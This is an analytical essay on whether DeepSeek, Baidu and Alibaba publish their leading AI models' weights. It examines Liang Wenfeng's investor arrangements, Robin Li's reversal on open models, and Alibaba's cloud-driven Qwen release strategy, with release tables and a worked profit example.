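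Liang gave up very little control in return. According to 黄 (2026), in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱*, most of the investors bought in through partnerships that he controls, and they have no votes and must keep their stakes for five years. They therefore can't vote to stop DeepSeek from publishing its best model. For now this protects openness better than a promise would, as long as Liang doesn't change his mind. If he did, the same arrangement would leave nobody able to stop him from closing the models.

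A listing would change the terms between Liang and his investors. After pausing its second funding round in July, DeepSeek reopened it in August and chose a bank in September to prepare a share sale on Shanghai's STAR Market. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the round had closed and that the shares could start trading early in 2027. 黄 points out that rules for a listed company would have to replace the private agreements between Liang and his backers. He could keep control through special voting shares, as founders elsewhere have done, but he would have to report results regularly to shareholders who had not attended the four-hour meeting where he spoke about restraint.

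黄 cites figures from The Information for the first seven months of 2026. DeepSeek had revenue of about 475 million yuan (some $70 million), roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, and a net loss of about 715 million yuan. It spent about 11 billion yuan on computing, up from 1.2 billion in 2025. In May, Liang had thought annual revenue of $1 billion might cover all the company's costs. DeepSeek spent more than that on computing alone in seven months, though much of the money bought chips it will use for years.

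An investor asked how Liang would balance pure research against the demands of public shareholders. Liang said he thought DeepSeek could have both. In the worst case, he said, if the technology stopped advancing, DeepSeek could put all its effort into selling API access, which would be enough to support a listed company. This is the most worrying answer in the transcript for anyone hoping that DeepSeek stays open, because that is when it would have the strongest motive to close the weights. Nearly all its income would come from the API, the one business that hosts can take. Hosts would also have years to learn to run a model that no longer changed, and their costs would fall towards DeepSeek's.

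However, nobody could point to a rule that DeepSeek was breaking. Liang told investors that the vision requiring openness is not written down anywhere, and that each employee may understand it differently. He meant this as a strength, because he thinks people should judge a vision by what a company does. But it also means that outsiders have no text to hold him to, and a successor would inherit no obligation. A listing document could create an obligation if DeepSeek put more in it than a description of its current strategy.

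### A model that helps to build the next one

DeepSeek sells tokens, but Liang said repeatedly that this was a by-product. He described the way to AGI as a staircase. The step for 2025 was a model that reasons before it answers, and the step for 2026 is the agent. The next is continual learning, by which he meant a model that could join a company and spend two months getting to know it, as a new employee does. Nobody has found a method for this that works. After that, he expected a model that could do research and develop its own successor, and only then robots.

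Liang said DeepSeek's next model was meant first to help the company's own researchers build its successor faster, and second to serve customers.

This makes it riskier to publish a leading model. A rival that downloads a good chatbot gains a product. If the model can also do AI research well, the rival can use it to speed up its own research, and may overtake the company that published it. In 2024 Liang had argued that secrecy protects a company only for a while, because others catch up. But if a model can do much of the work of building its successor, a small lead may grow instead of shrinking, and secrecy would be more valuable than he suggested. He told the investors that AI speeding up AI research would help DeepSeek reach its goal, but he did not discuss how it might affect the case for publishing models.

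Continual learning would also make it less clear whether DeepSeek was keeping Liang's promise that the published model and the hosted one are the same. Published weights are fixed, so if the hosted model kept learning from its users, the published copy would be out of date within weeks, though DeepSeek could still truthfully say that it had released the model. The kuber.studio post makes the related point that a model that has spent months learning one customer's business is hard to replace with a cheaper one. So if Liang achieves continual learning, the breakthrough he most wants, the company that takes less may no longer always win.

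He might also come to think that such a model was too dangerous to publish. As ChinaTalk observed, the dangers of AGI never come up in the four-hour meeting. A developer that fears what strangers might do with its model has a reason besides profit to withhold it. The government might also decide that such a model was too dangerous to publish before Liang did. In October 2026, the Commerce Ministry proposed requiring approval before companies share frontier models abroad, although Brand and Lambert (2026) note in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that open-source technologies would get it automatically. Liang may have thought about all this and seen no reason to raise it at a meeting about money, but the transcript doesn't show what he would do.

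He did not expect to face the question soon. He told the investors that overtaking the United States across the board was unrealistic while the Americans had at least ten times the computing power. He believed the largest American models used about 800 billion of their weights for each token, while China's used tens of billions. He would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's to train a model that size, and DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of an older Nvidia type. He aimed to be three to six months behind with a fraction of the computing power, and perhaps ahead in a few areas. So when he said the strongest model would probably be open, he was talking about a model he expected to be behind the best American ones.

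### Restraint when there is little to give up

The kuber.studio post makes the sceptical case well, mostly by pointing to scarcity. A hedge fund paid DeepSeek's bills, export controls limited its chips, and Chinese consumers pay little for software, so DeepSeek gave up much less than it seemed to by renouncing profit. The talk of restraint was also a good sales pitch. It suggested that Liang would not waste investors' money competing over chatbots, while the reference to a tenth of world GDP suggested how rich they might still become.

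The blog still "mostly" believes him, partly because DeepSeek had done nearly everything he described before it had outside investors to impress. The record since R1 supports this.

| Date | Release | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | R1 | MIT |
| May 2025 | R1-0528, an update | MIT |
| August 2025 | V3.1 | MIT |
| September 2025 | V3.2-Exp, an experimental model with cheaper handling of long texts | MIT |
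| December 2025 | V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale | MIT |
| April 2026 | V4 preview | MIT |
| September 2026 | V4.1-Flash | MIT |
| October 2026 | V4.1-Flash-1017, an update | MIT |
| October 2026 | DeepInfer | Apache 2.0 |
| December 2026 | DeepInfer code for Huawei's Ascend chips | Apache 2.0 |

The last four rows matter most because they date from after the first round closed. By then DeepSeek had shareholders, heavy spending and a listing in view, but it still published V4.1-Flash and its October update on the same terms as R1. It also cut its API prices with the September release, saying it was passing its savings on to customers. The price cut looks like the restraint Liang described, but it may also have been a response to competition. 黄 reports that OpenAI had cut the price of one of its cheaper models by 80%, and that Alibaba and Tencent had also cut prices.

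So the record is good evidence against the charge that Liang was performing for investors, but it does little to answer the point about scarcity, since DeepSeek has been short of chips and behind the best American models throughout. The blog suggests watching the payback period once a model can learn continually. If DeepSeek still prices its service to repay the hardware in ten months when customers would pay ten times as much, Liang meant what he said. This is a fair test of his restraint. A company that passed it would lose little by publishing its weights, but it could also pass while keeping them closed.

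## Baidu: Robin Li's reversal

Robin Li, Baidu's founder, chairman and chief executive, spent 2024 explaining why customers should not want open models. Baidu already had a famous chatbot and a large cloud business, whereas Liang's DeepSeek was publishing models before it had much to sell. Within a month of DeepSeek releasing R1, Li had decided to publish the weights of Baidu's next flagship model. Because he argued both sides in public, readers can see which of his old arguments he answered and which he stopped making.

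### Li's case for closed models

In late 2023 Li was complaining about the number of Chinese models, not their openness. According to TMTPost, he told a Shenzhen audience that November that many of the country's 200-odd models had few users and that so much duplication wasted resources. He concluded that more companies should build applications. The same complaint could also be an argument for open weights, since a company that can download a good model has less reason to train its own.

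According to *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu's Li Says* (Liu, 2024), Li told employees in an internal speech on 11 April 2024 that most open models were small and that nobody had tested them at scale. He said the best models in both China and the United States were closed, and that closed models also had a cost advantage and responded faster. He also said that only a closed model could earn enough to pay for the computing power and talent that a good model requires.

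Li thought the comparison with open-source software misled people. Programmers can read and improve Linux's code, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Meta encouraged outsiders to contribute to its open-weight Llama models, but Li pointed out that Meta was still the main developer.

Others in the industry disagreed. At a Harvard forum the same month, Zhou Hongyi, head of the Chinese security company 360, called claims that open models were inferior "nonsense", according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2024). Li criticised the inefficiency of open models again at a developer conference in Shenzhen that April. By July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, he sounded more neutral. He said open and closed models were both useless without applications, according to Liu's *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech* (2024).

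Li made his fullest case for closed models in September 2024, in a question-and-answer session with employees, the contents of which Sina Technology obtained. In the English version, Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024), he proposed calling closed models "commercial models", because many customers share the cost of developing them and of the machines that run them. He said Baidu kept its GPUs, the chips that run the models, busy more than 90% of the time. A company that downloads an open model has to supply its own chips, which may sit idle for much of the day.

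For example, suppose a server costs 900 yuan a day and can produce a billion tokens a day. At 90% use, it produces 900 million tokens at 1 yuan per million. A company that runs the same server only for its own staff, at 9% use, gets 90 million tokens and pays 10 yuan per million, even though the open model itself is free. Li therefore thought open models had no advantage in business, and saw their value in education and research, where people want to know how a model works.

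(Wallstreetcn's translation has customers calling Ernie "over 6 billion times a day". The real figure was probably 600 million, since Baidu later reported 1.65 billion for December, after a year of rapid growth.)

Li also told employees that he expected the gap between models to widen. A company that could always stay 12 to 18 months ahead would be invincible, he said, and one that always stayed six months ahead would still win, perhaps with 70% of the market while competitors had 20% or 10%. Two months earlier, Liang had told Waves that secrecy protects a company only temporarily. Li was imagining a company that keeps renewing its lead, and such a company would lose much of that lead by publishing its weights.

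### February 2025: curiosity and adoption

By early 2025, Baidu had lost ground to its rivals. It launched Ernie Bot in March 2023 and claimed more than 100 million users by the end of that year (Lim, 2025, *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up*). According to Fortune (2025), chatbots from ByteDance and Moonshot then overtook it in popularity, while developers around the world paid more attention to the open models of Alibaba and DeepSeek. Lim also cites a report that Apple had struggled to get Baidu's model to work on iPhones and was considering Alibaba's instead.

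On 11 February, Li said at the World Governments Summit in Dubai that "innovation can't be planned" and that a company can only create the conditions for it. He also said that openness spreads a technology faster because it makes people curious enough to try it.

He gave investors the same reason a week later, when a Citigroup analyst asked why Baidu planned to open-source Ernie 4.5. According to the transcript, *BIDU Q4 2024 Earnings Call*, he said Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that "open sourcing the best models can greatly help adoption", since people naturally want to try an open model. Ernie 4.5 would be Baidu's best model yet, and he wanted to make it easier for customers to try. Baidu would also stop charging for Ernie Bot, so that people could compare it with free rivals on equal terms. Dao Insights reported that some saw the decision to make Ernie Bot free as an admission of defeat.

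Li added that Baidu made the decision out of deep confidence in its technological leadership. That was an odd reason to give the model away, because in September he had treated a lead as something that wins a company most of the market. Baidu's lead was also doubtful, since Li said in the same answer that Ernie's last major upgrade had been in October 2023, sixteen months earlier.

Li's argument about adoption assumes that many people who haven't tried the model would use it if they did. This reasonably described Baidu's position among developers, though the company had less trouble reaching consumers, since hundreds of millions of people used its search app. Like other arguments based on a need for attention, Li's weakens at the frontier. But he did speak of opening "the best models", and he promised to publish Baidu's best without the "probably" that Liang later used.

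The promise covered only the Ernie 4.5 series, and Baidu set a date for it, 30 June, which made it easy to check. Li made the promise to investors, which gave it some weight, but Baidu had opened the call with the usual warning that results might differ from its expectations and that it would not necessarily update them.

### Ten models on 30 June 2025

Baidu published ten variants of Ernie 4.5 on the date it had announced. They ranged from 0.3 billion to 424 billion parameters, or weights. The smallest could run on an ordinary laptop, while the largest needed a server and could interpret images as well as text. Baidu licensed all ten under Apache 2.0 and also released software for training them further (ERNIEKit) and for running them (FastDeploy).

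In Baidu's own tests, the base version of its 300-billion-parameter language model beat DeepSeek-V3's base version on 22 of 28 benchmarks. That was a good result for an open model, but V3 was six months old and DeepSeek had since released stronger models. The ten variants did not include Ernie X1, the reasoning model that Baidu had launched in March to compete with R1.

Baidu began offering Ernie 4.5 as a service on 16 March and published the model 106 days later. Nobody else could sell it in the meantime. This did other companies little harm because they could use DeepSeek's models, but the same delay would matter far more at the frontier. A company with a lead of about three months, like that of the best closed US models, could wait 106 days, collect all the income from being ahead, and still truthfully say that it had published its flagship. Li's promise to open Baidu's best model would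 therefore mean much less from a company in the lead, unless it came with a deadline.

### The models after Ernie 4.5

Baidu's model list has two generations between Ernie 4.5 and the models it published in November 2026, and the company seems to have kept both closed. ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) traces Baidu's change of policy and mentions no release between 4.5 and 5.5, though it may have left one out.

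| Model | Launch | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | March 2025 | Published 30 June 2025, Apache 2.0 |
| Ernie X1 | March 2025 | Not in the June 2025 release |
| Ernie 5.0 | November 2025 | No known release |
| Ernie 5.1 | May 2026 | No known release |
| Ernie 5.5 Flash Base | 5 November 2026 | Published the same day, Baidu's own licence |
| Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview | 11 November 2026 | Published 24 November 2026, Apache 2.0 |
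| Two specialised Ernie models | 12 November 2026 | Offered through the API |

In August 2026, after Baidu's last apparently closed model and before its first new open one, Li admitted that the company had fallen behind. A JPMorgan analyst had asked on an earnings call how Ernie compared with its rivals. According to IT之家's Chinese transcript of the questions and answers, *百度 2026 Q2 业绩会实录* (2026), Li replied that Baidu had made mistakes but was confident of returning Ernie to the first tier. He said Baidu would concentrate on the abilities its own products need, such as search and digital humans. He did not mention open weights in his answer.

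Baidu published Ernie 5.5 Flash Base less than three months later. The model has 280 billion parameters and uses 14 billion of them for each token. A base model has been through only the first and most expensive stage of training, on a huge amount of text, and developers have to train it further before it works well as an assistant. Baidu said in *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) that it hoped to spare developers the cost of that first stage and give researchers a clean starting point for comparing training methods.

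Li had already accepted the first reason, research, as one of two uses for open models in 2024. The duplication he complained of in 2023 came from many companies each paying for the first stage, so he could have given the second reason for publishing Ernie that year. Neither reason weakens at the frontier, because a better base model saves other developers more. But both are about what others gain, and a leading company would also be giving rivals a base for competing products. Baidu may have had this in mind when it chose the licence. TrustList's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) notes that Baidu wrote its own terms for the model instead of using a standard open-source licence.

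Baidu offered the finished model, Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview, through its API on 11 November, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026). It published the weights 13 days later, whereas the previous wait had been 106 days. TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026) confirms that this version came with the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Developers usually give the name "Flash" to their smaller, cheaper models, and Baidu has not shown what it would do with a larger model in the 5.5 series.

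At Baidu's annual conference on 12 November, Li talked mainly about how companies should reorganise themselves around AI. He gave Baidu's adaptation of open models as an example of a mistake. Its engineers had once been keen to adapt them for particular products, he said in 第一财经's *李彦宏：AI变革时代百度踩过这些坑* (2026), and the results were good until newer models overtook them. Baidu then forbade its business departments to train their own models. Li was talking about using open models, not releasing them, but a week earlier Baidu had published a base model for outsiders to adapt in much the same way.

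### Answered, overtaken or dropped

Li came closest to addressing his old claim that the best models were closed when he credited DeepSeek with showing the value of opening "the best models". In doing so, he accepted that an open model could be one of them. His old claim was true of the United States in 2024 and still is in December 2026, when the highest-scoring public model is closed. In China, though, DeepSeek's R1 proved it wrong within a year.

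Li never publicly withdrew the argument about idle chips, but Baidu's business undermined it. On the February 2025 call, executives said that Qianfan, Baidu's platform for selling access to models, already offered DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Customers who use an open model on Qianfan share Baidu's chips just as Ernie customers do. Li's argument was about sharing machines versus owning them, and third-party hosts let people share machines for open models too.

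By November 2026 Li was describing this market himself, saying in 财经网's *百度世界2026* (2026) that buyers find the same model at different prices and in uneven quality across all sorts of suppliers. Baidu had set up an exchange where suppliers sell tokens, and it tests whether they serve the model they advertise. After a month the exchange had over 100 suppliers and handled more than 700 billion tokens a day. Baidu therefore benefits when other companies publish good models, regardless of how Ernie ranks, but that gives it no reason to publish its own.

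The argument about idle chips was also hard to reconcile with keeping models closed. If customers pay more when they run a model themselves, few will leave Baidu's service for a free copy, so Baidu loses little by publishing one. Liang made nearly the same argument about costs to his investors in 2026, saying that hosts could not run DeepSeek's models as cheaply as DeepSeek could, but he reached the opposite conclusion from Li.

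Li's remark that outsiders don't improve open models is still partly right. People who download Ernie can't correct its weights the way programmers correct Linux's code. But companies improve one another's models when they publish how theirs work. Ernie 5.5 Flash, for example, uses multi-head latent attention, the memory-saving design that DeepSeek published with V2 in May 2024, a month after Li told employees that open models hardly mattered.

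Li simply dropped the claim that only closed models can pay for talent and computing power. Asked about strategy on a call in February 2025, he explained how openness would bring in users but not how those users would pay for the next model. Baidu had the money to leave that question open, with 139 billion yuan in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2024 and advertising bringing in 65% of its core revenue. The head of its cloud business said on the same call that customers who began by paying for models tended to buy other cloud services later, but closed models can make money this way too.

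Li's view of leads has also changed, though he has never said so. In 2024 he expected the gap between models to grow. On the August 2026 call, Baidu answered a question about Ernie by saying that a different model pulls ahead in some respect every few months and that none can stay ahead in everything. Anyone who believes this has less reason to guard a lead, but the belief is also convenient for Baidu, which has lost its lead.

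### What Baidu would do with a lead

The kindest interpretation is that Li changed his mind because of new evidence. R1 spread faster than any Chinese model before it, and he told investors plainly that he had learned from a much smaller competitor. Baidu then published on the exact day it had promised, and it published again in November 2026 after a much shorter wait. If this fully explains the reversal, Baidu would keep publishing its flagships after regaining a lead, because Li would value wide use more than exclusive sales.

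A less kind interpretation is that Baidu was losing and copied the company that had beaten it. Meta and Alibaba had attracted many developers with open models by 2024, but Li was unimpressed as long as he could present Baidu as a leader. He changed his mind when staying closed had stopped working. On this account, if Baidu had the best model in China or the world, it would sell that model only as a service and publish smaller or older ones.

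R1's success was both evidence that opening models could work and a threat to Baidu, so both explanations are probably partly true. Baidu was behind at the time of both the 2025 and 2026 releases, so neither helps distinguish between the explanations. The models in between are better evidence. If Li had become convinced that opening the best model was good business, Baidu should have opened X1, Ernie 5.0 and Ernie 5.1 too. The second explanation accounts for keeping them closed, if Baidu seriously hoped to sell them on their merits, and for opening the next generation after admitting that Ernie had dropped out of the first tier. This favours the second, less kind explanation, but only slightly, because it is unclear whether 5.0 and 5.1 stayed closed.

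Baidu also has more to lose now than in 2025. Selling access to models was still a small part of its cloud infrastructure revenue in August 2026. But 杨 (2026) reports in *百度Q3财报* that outside customers paid more than twelve times as much for tokens on Qianfan in the third quarter as a year earlier. Some of that money is for other companies' models, which Baidu would keep selling whatever it did with Ernie. If Ernie became the best of these models, its share would presumably grow quickly, but other hosts could take that income if Baidu published the weights. Li has not said why he would accept that loss. Unless he does, it seems more likely that a Baidu in the lead would publish its Flash models promptly and hold back its flagship at least until someone else caught up.

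## Alibaba: open models to sell cloud computing

Alibaba has published hundreds of Qwen models, but since January 2025 it has sold its top "Max" models only as a service, with one exception. Baidu seems likely to do roughly the same if it takes the lead. Alibaba has a better business reason for openness than most of its competitors because it rents out computing power, which anyone who downloads a large free model needs in order to run it.

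### What Tsai and Zhou said

Joe Tsai, Alibaba's co-founder and chairman, said at a CNBC forum in Singapore in March 2025 that new uses of AI would come from freely available models, because they let small businesses and individuals build things the big companies had not imagined. According to Alibaba (2025), he thought the contest between open and closed models mattered more than the one between countries. The company had just announced that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, so it would profit if many people built applications.

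Tsai made that connection himself in June, at the VivaTech conference in Paris. In Computer Weekly's *Innovation culture is in our DNA, says Alibaba chairman*, he explained that opening a model helps to build an ecosystem, which then drives demand for AI. (The article attaches this remark to Qwen2.5-Max, which Alibaba in fact kept closed.)

Tsai was most explicit in February 2026, at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. According to Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026), he said that companies that only make models find it hard to earn money from open ones, while "full-stack" companies such as Alibaba and Google can earn it elsewhere. "Our Qwen model is open source, but we also run our cloud business," he said, adding that Alibaba made money because people trained and ran their models on its machines.

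Google is a difficult case for Tsai's argument. It also has a large cloud business, yet it sells its best models, the Gemini series, only as a service and publishes the weights of a smaller family called Gemma. Owning a cloud business explains how a company can afford to give a model away, but it doesn't mean the company will give away its best one.

Zhou Jingren, the technology chief of Alibaba Cloud, has the most say over which models Alibaba opens. He gave his reasons in an April 2025 interview with the Chinese outlet LatePost, translated by Pandaily as *The Mind Behind Qwen3*. He expected models to become a basic input for business, as computing and storage already are, and thought free ones would spread faster. He also expected outside developers and companies to improve the technology. He thought staying closed was riskier, because open technology at least catches up with closed technology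 and often overtakes it.

LatePost asked Zhou about a remark by Harry Shum, his former colleague at Microsoft, that the company in first place always stays closed and the one in second place opens up. Zhou replied with examples of successful open-source software and did not say what Alibaba would do if it were in first place. His point about catching up has the same weakness as Liang's, since a leader can earn a great deal before its competitors catch up.

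On state television in January 2026, Zhou voiced the same worry about monopoly as Liang had in 2023. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*, he said that only a few companies can pay for the computing AI needs, and that a technology this important should not belong to a few. But Alibaba was selling its most capable model, Qwen3-Max, as a closed service at the time. Zhou may well believe what he said, but that belief had not been enough to make Alibaba publish the model.

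### When giving a model away pays

Economists call two products complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. A company that sells both can gain by giving one away, as long as it earns more from the other.

Alibaba uses its open models to sell computing power. Zhang Liang, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, said on the same programme that customers with technical skills can rent machines through a platform called PAI and run open models on them. Those with less expertise can use another platform, Bailian, to call models through an API. Some customers would never have bought a closed model. The founder of a robotics company said his engineers had to build Qwen into a model of their own, which they couldn't do with a closed one.

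However, a customer with free weights can rent the machines to run them from anyone. Suppose a cloud company has a new model. If it published the weights, it would win 30% of the business of running the model. If it kept the model closed, it would have all of that business, but there would be less of it. The table compares the company's profit, in millions of yuan a year, when free rival models are about as good and when its model is the best in the world.

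| | Free rivals about as good | Best model in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' spending if closed | 100 | 2,000 |
| Profit on each yuan if closed | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| **Profit if closed** | **20** | **1,200** |
| Customers' spending if published | 500 | 5,000 |
| The company's 30% share | 150 | 1,500 |
| Profit on each yuan if published | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Profit if published** | **30** | **300** |

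When rivals' models are about as good, publishing a model is profitable because it multiplies customers' spending by five, and the company could not have charged much for a closed model anyway. If the company has the best model in the world, publishing it still brings in far more users, but the company gives up three-quarters of its profit.

In general, publishing pays only if it multiplies customers' spending by more than *c* / (*p* × *s*). Here *c* is the profit on each yuan if the model is closed, *p* is the profit on each yuan if it is published, and *s* is the company's share of the spending once it is published. That threshold is 3.3 in the middle column and 10 in the right-hand one. Getting closer to the frontier raises *c*, because customers have fewer alternatives. It probably also reduces how much publishing can increase spending, because the best model attracts customers even when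 it is closed.

A company could realistically earn little profit from a model after publishing it. Zhou told LatePost that DeepSeek's 545% profit figure was an idealised calculation, because a real cloud provider can't turn customers away or slow them down at busy times.

The example also assumes that the company has spare machines, which Alibaba often doesn't. Zhou said in April 2025 that demand for its model services had exceeded supply. At a staff meeting in March 2026, he admitted that computing resources were tight, according to Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* (2026). If Alibaba can already rent out every chip it owns, more demand may raise its prices but can't increase the amount it sells. It might then earn more by using a chip to serve a closed flagship model than by leasing it to a customer running a free one.

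### Three billion downloads

*Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Alibaba had published more than 460 models and people had downloaded them over 3 billion times. It is much less clear that this helped Alibaba sell cloud computing.

Alibaba points out that its cloud revenue grew by 34% in the quarter to September 2025, but AI was raising demand for every cloud company. Lu (2026), in *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*, cites figures from the research firm IDC showing that ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, had 49.2% of China's AI cloud market in the first half of 2025, while Alibaba had 27%. ByteDance had a much smaller open-source following, so Liang may have been too quick to tell his investors that ByteDance's closed models had brought it no advantage. Lu also notes that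 in late February 2026 Qwen was missing from the week's top five on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. However, the television host who interviewed Zhou credited Qwen with more than a third of China's market for large models.

Many of the downloads could never have led to cloud sales. Zhou told LatePost that Alibaba chose Qwen3's sizes to suit different users, with a 4-billion-weight model for phones and an 8-billion-weight model for PCs and cars. The largest models create demand for Alibaba's servers, but a model that runs on a phone does not.

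Taken literally, the cloud argument is therefore a reason to publish the largest models, and gives little reason to publish small ones. Alibaba has mostly published its small models and withheld the largest. The small models work more like free samples, getting developers used to Qwen so that some later pay for the larger versions. This is a good reason to publish small models, and would remain one at the frontier, but it depends on Alibaba keeping better models to sell.

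### Lin Junyang leaves

Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, was its best-known advocate of openness. He took charge of Qwen in 2022, according to a timeline by Caixin Global (2026). Former team members told 36Kr that Alibaba committed to open source early because Lin and another technical leader, Zhou Chang, pushed for it while the big technology companies were still debating it, KrASIA reports. But when LatePost asked Zhou Jingren about discussions among senior managers, he said there had been no heated ones.

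On 4 March 2026, two days after Alibaba released a set of small Qwen3.5 models, Lin announced on X that he was leaving. Yu Bowen, the head of post-training, resigned the same day. The lead developer of Qwen's coding models had left in January.

Accounts of Lin's reasons differ. Lu's source blamed Alibaba's practice of having teams compete on the same project. Recode China AI pointed to a reorganisation that would have narrowed his role. In April, the Financial Times' *China’s Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* reported that senior managers had put pressure on him over the cost of training open models, especially after MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot released models that were better at coding. These accounts could all be true, but only the last one includes openness as part of the cause.

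A person familiar with Alibaba's strategy told the Financial Times that Lin's team had focused too much on rankings and open source, "which doesn't provide value for the cloud business". Two months earlier in Dubai, Tsai had said nearly the opposite. Lu's source, who was close to Alibaba Cloud, agreed with Tsai, saying that models alone won't protect a company from competitors, the money is in selling computing power, and open models build the global influence this requires. Both sources were anonymous, so their accounts count for less than Tsai's public statement, but they suggest that people inside Alibaba disagreed about whether his reason was true.

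Alibaba was also changing what it sold. In February 2025, chief executive Eddie Wu told investors that Alibaba's main goal was AGI. On an earnings call in March 2026, he said that selling access to models by usage would become a key driver of the cloud business. He also combined the company's model and application teams into a unit called the Alibaba Token Hub. According to the Financial Times, selling model access by usage still brought in only a small share of cloud revenue, and most of Alibaba's cloud AI income came from leasing GPUs.

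This affects openness more than Lin's departure does. A company that leases GPUs hardly cares whose model runs on them, so a popular free model helps its business, but a company that sells tokens wants a model that others can't sell. As Alibaba moves from leasing machines to selling tokens, Tsai's argument for openness applies to less of its income, whether or not Qwen reaches the frontier.

Alibaba declined to comment to the Financial Times. It had released three closed models by early April, though a Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore said the company still stressed that it would keep publishing open ones. Bloomberg's own explanation was that closed models give Alibaba more control and let it charge more users directly. None of Alibaba's leaders seems to have explained in public why some models are open and others closed. Tsai came closest in a talk published by Stanford GSB (2026)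 in March, though he was discussing investment. He said Alibaba should judge demand by what its customers will need, not by "some philosophical pursuit of AGI".

### What Wu promised on 5 March

The day after Lin's announcement, Wu wrote to staff that Alibaba would "continue to adhere to its open-source model strategy" and recruit more top talent. Whether he kept his word depends on what the strategy was. The dates of the 2026 open releases below come mostly from Qwen's GitHub list. The May date for Qwen3.7-Max comes from WaveSpeedAI, which resells access to models.

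| Date | Model or event | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | Closed |
| 29 April 2025 | Qwen3, eight sizes including the flagship | Published |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max-Preview | Closed |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5, including a model with 397 billion weights | Published |
| 2 March 2026 | Small Qwen3.5 models | Published |
| 4 March 2026 | Lin announces his departure | |
| 5 March 2026 | Wu's email to staff | |
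| 16 and 22 April 2026 | Two Qwen3.6 models, with 35 and 27 billion weights | Published |
| Spring 2026 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Closed |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| 3 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Text-only version published 12 August |
| 14 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | Published |
| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Closed, with smaller Qwen4 models to follow |

Alibaba's most capable model was open for about five months in 2025, from the release of Qwen3 until the release of Qwen3-Max. When Wu wrote his email, the company had been selling a closed flagship for half a year. A promise to "continue" its existing strategy did not cover flagships, so Alibaba did not break it by keeping Qwen3.7-Max or Qwen4-Max closed.

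Alibaba's executives tended to make the policy sound more open than it was, which gave staff and outside developers some reason to expect more. In July 2025, Alibaba Cloud vice-president Ye Jieping said that Qwen had achieved "full-scale and full-modality open-sourcing", according to China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025). But Qwen2.5-Max had been closed since January. Tsai also left out a closed model, Qwen3-Max, when he said "Our Qwen model is open source".

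Alibaba came closest to breaking the promise in April. The larger of its two open Qwen3.6 models had less than a tenth as many weights as the largest open Qwen3.5 model, and nothing bigger followed until August. But Wu had named no size or date, so Alibaba could hardly break the promise without giving up open models altogether. He was also writing to a team that had just lost its leader and might lose more people, so he had good reason to reassure them and no reason to be precise.

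### An open flagship in August, a closed one in November

Alibaba made an exception by opening Qwen3.8-Max, which it had previewed in Shanghai in July, days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* calls this a strategic shift, since Alibaba had kept its best models closed while other Chinese companies traded the lead in open models.

The timing fits the middle column of the example. Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and cost $1.13 per task, while Kimi K3 scored 60 and cost $0.86. Alibaba would have struggled to sell a closed model that was slightly worse and more expensive than an open one, so it gave up little by publishing the weights, and it got attention for doing so.

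Alibaba also kept some features exclusive to its own service. According to the model card, the published version reads only text and always reasons before it answers, while the version on Alibaba's service also handles images and can skip the reasoning. By contrast, Liang had told his investors that DeepSeek would never publish a worse model than the one it served.

Alibaba also wrote its own licence for Qwen3.8-Max, but released the smaller Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that a business that sells access to the large model, or sells a work assistant built on it, needs a separate licence if its revenue exceeds $50 million in any twelve months. Qwen's licence text exempts companies that use the model only internally.

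These terms suit a cloud company because a manufacturer can run the model for its own staff, perhaps on machines rented from Alibaba, but a rival cloud can't sell it without Alibaba's permission. Alibaba would not have restricted hosts if it shared Liang's confidence that they take no revenue from an open model.

Suppose such a licence lets the company in the example keep 80% of the business instead of 30%. When free rivals are about as good, publishing now pays if it raises customers' spending by just over a quarter. With the best model in the world, the company would earn 800 million yuan by publishing, up from 300 million. It could still earn more from a closed model, 1,200 million, but a good reputation or pressure from officials might make up for the smaller gap. A restrictive licence is therefore the most likely way for Alibaba to publish a leading model, though developers would get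 less freedom than they had with Qwen3.

With Qwen4-Max, Alibaba returned to its usual practice. The launch announcement did not mention weights for the model, as PyTorchKR notes, though Alibaba could still publish them later. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports Alibaba's claim that the model beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks.

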